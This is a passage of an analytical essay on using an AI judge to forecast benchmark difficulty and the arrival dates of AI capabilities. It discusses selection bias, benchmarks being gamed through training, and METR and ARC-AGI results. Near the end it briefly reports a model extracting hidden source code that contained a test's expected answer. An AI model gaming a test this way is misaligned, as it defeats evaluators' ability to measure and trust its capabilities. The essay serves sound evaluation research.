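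This kind of selection makes the remaining tasks look harder than they will be for the next model. Suppose a team writes 100 tasks of similar length. The best model always solves 50 and always fails the other 50 because of particular gaps in its skills. The team keeps only the 50 failures, so the model scores 0%. A second model also fails 50 of the original 100, but it has different gaps. If 40 of its failures are among the tasks the team kept, it scores 20%. If only 25 are, it scores 50%. The benchmark would show rapid progress even though the second model is no more able overall than the first.

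A judge that reads only the tasks might avoid this problem. It would rate the discarded and remaining tasks about equally hard and predict about 50% for either model, which is badly wrong for the first model but could be right for the second. A formula fitted to the first model's results would predict well for that model but badly for the second. Anyone forecasting later models should therefore be wary of training a judge on current models' failures.

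Once a benchmark matters, developers can also train for it. They can have a model write similar tasks, check its solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose. It cites a Gemini 3 model that used the correct ARC number codes for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the codes. In the Rasch model, such training lowers the difficulty of one family of tasks and leaves the rest unchanged.

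Time horizons may be open to the same effect. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, on publicly known topics, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, even unintentionally. When METR dropped the handful of public tasks from its newer set, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, a difference of three quarters of a doubling. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR suspects that the model is strong at optimisation tasks, which several of the public ones are.

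To make it harder to train for the benchmark, the ARC Prize Foundation published only 25 of ARC-AGI-3's 135 games and deliberately made the private ones different. According to ARC Prize, one competition entrant found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. A judge shown only the public games would therefore be rating an unrepresentative sample.

### Does the order of tasks survive?

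A defender of judged difficulty can grant all this and still argue that the order of tasks is stable. Models may improve faster than expected, and whole benchmarks may become easier, but models should still solve the easier tasks before the harder ones. A forecaster would then predict the order correctly even if the predicted dates were wrong.

METR's data offer some support. METR fitted its curves in several ways and tested each on families of tasks left out of the fit. The most accurate version gave every model the same slope, as one would expect if models moved along a fixed scale as they improved. This is weak evidence about single tasks, though, because two tasks of the same length could swap places on the scale without changing the slope.

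Results on individual tasks are less reassuring. METR lists the public tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate below 100%, and gives the rates for both Opus models.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Local research question | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
| Training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Faster inference on coding contests | 25% | 100% |
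| Small-scale scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing an embedding | 50% | 100% |

The older model failed the first three tasks every time, so its results could not show which were harder. Its successor still failed one and almost always solved the other two. These are only six tasks with a few runs each, so small differences between them mean nothing. But they show that a judge could be most useful for ordering tasks that a model always fails.

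A ranking of tasks by difficulty is less likely to hold across different kinds of work. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take people half a day, but almost no chance of completing games that take them eight minutes. The games would have ranked as easier by human time.

ARC Prize could run a good test by giving the private games to a judge whose training data end before March 2026 and asking it to rank them by difficulty for AI. It could then compare this ranking with the order in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra solved the games in the standard harness. Human completion times would be a suitable baseline.

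### Which decisions the forecasts can support

A judge does not need to be very accurate to screen a draft benchmark, because the team needs only a rough order of difficulty for existing models, and a pilot run will expose serious mistakes. The trend can also help the team choose task lengths. On the curve used earlier for METR's tasks, scores on a benchmark consisting only of tasks at today's horizon would rise from 50% to about 86% after the horizon doubled three times. A team that wants its benchmark to last a year should therefore include tasks well beyond today's horizon, and this would still work if the estimated lengths were off by a factor of three.

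Mistakes also do little harm when a judge chooses which tasks to run on a new model. If the judge aims for tasks near the model's expected limit and some turn out to be too easy or too hard, the tester loses a little money and learns from the results.

Predicting when a dangerous capability will arrive is harder. In the example of the 16-hour task, a threefold error and the three doubling times together give a range of four months to two and a half years. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that a new harness or skill can put the actual date outside even that range. Dangerous tasks are also more likely to involve adversaries, unclear goals and long projects, for which the scale has few anchors. A forecast that sets the date too late could leave no time to prepare safeguards.

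A judge also cannot replace the tests themselves. To assess Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) spent ten business days running it on five tasks, including a constrained contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Running a model also reveals behaviour that nobody would predict from reading the task, such as when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A judge's forecast can help a safety team decide when to begin such tests. With a forecast range of four to thirty months, the team should have the tests ready by the fourth month and repeat them with each major release.
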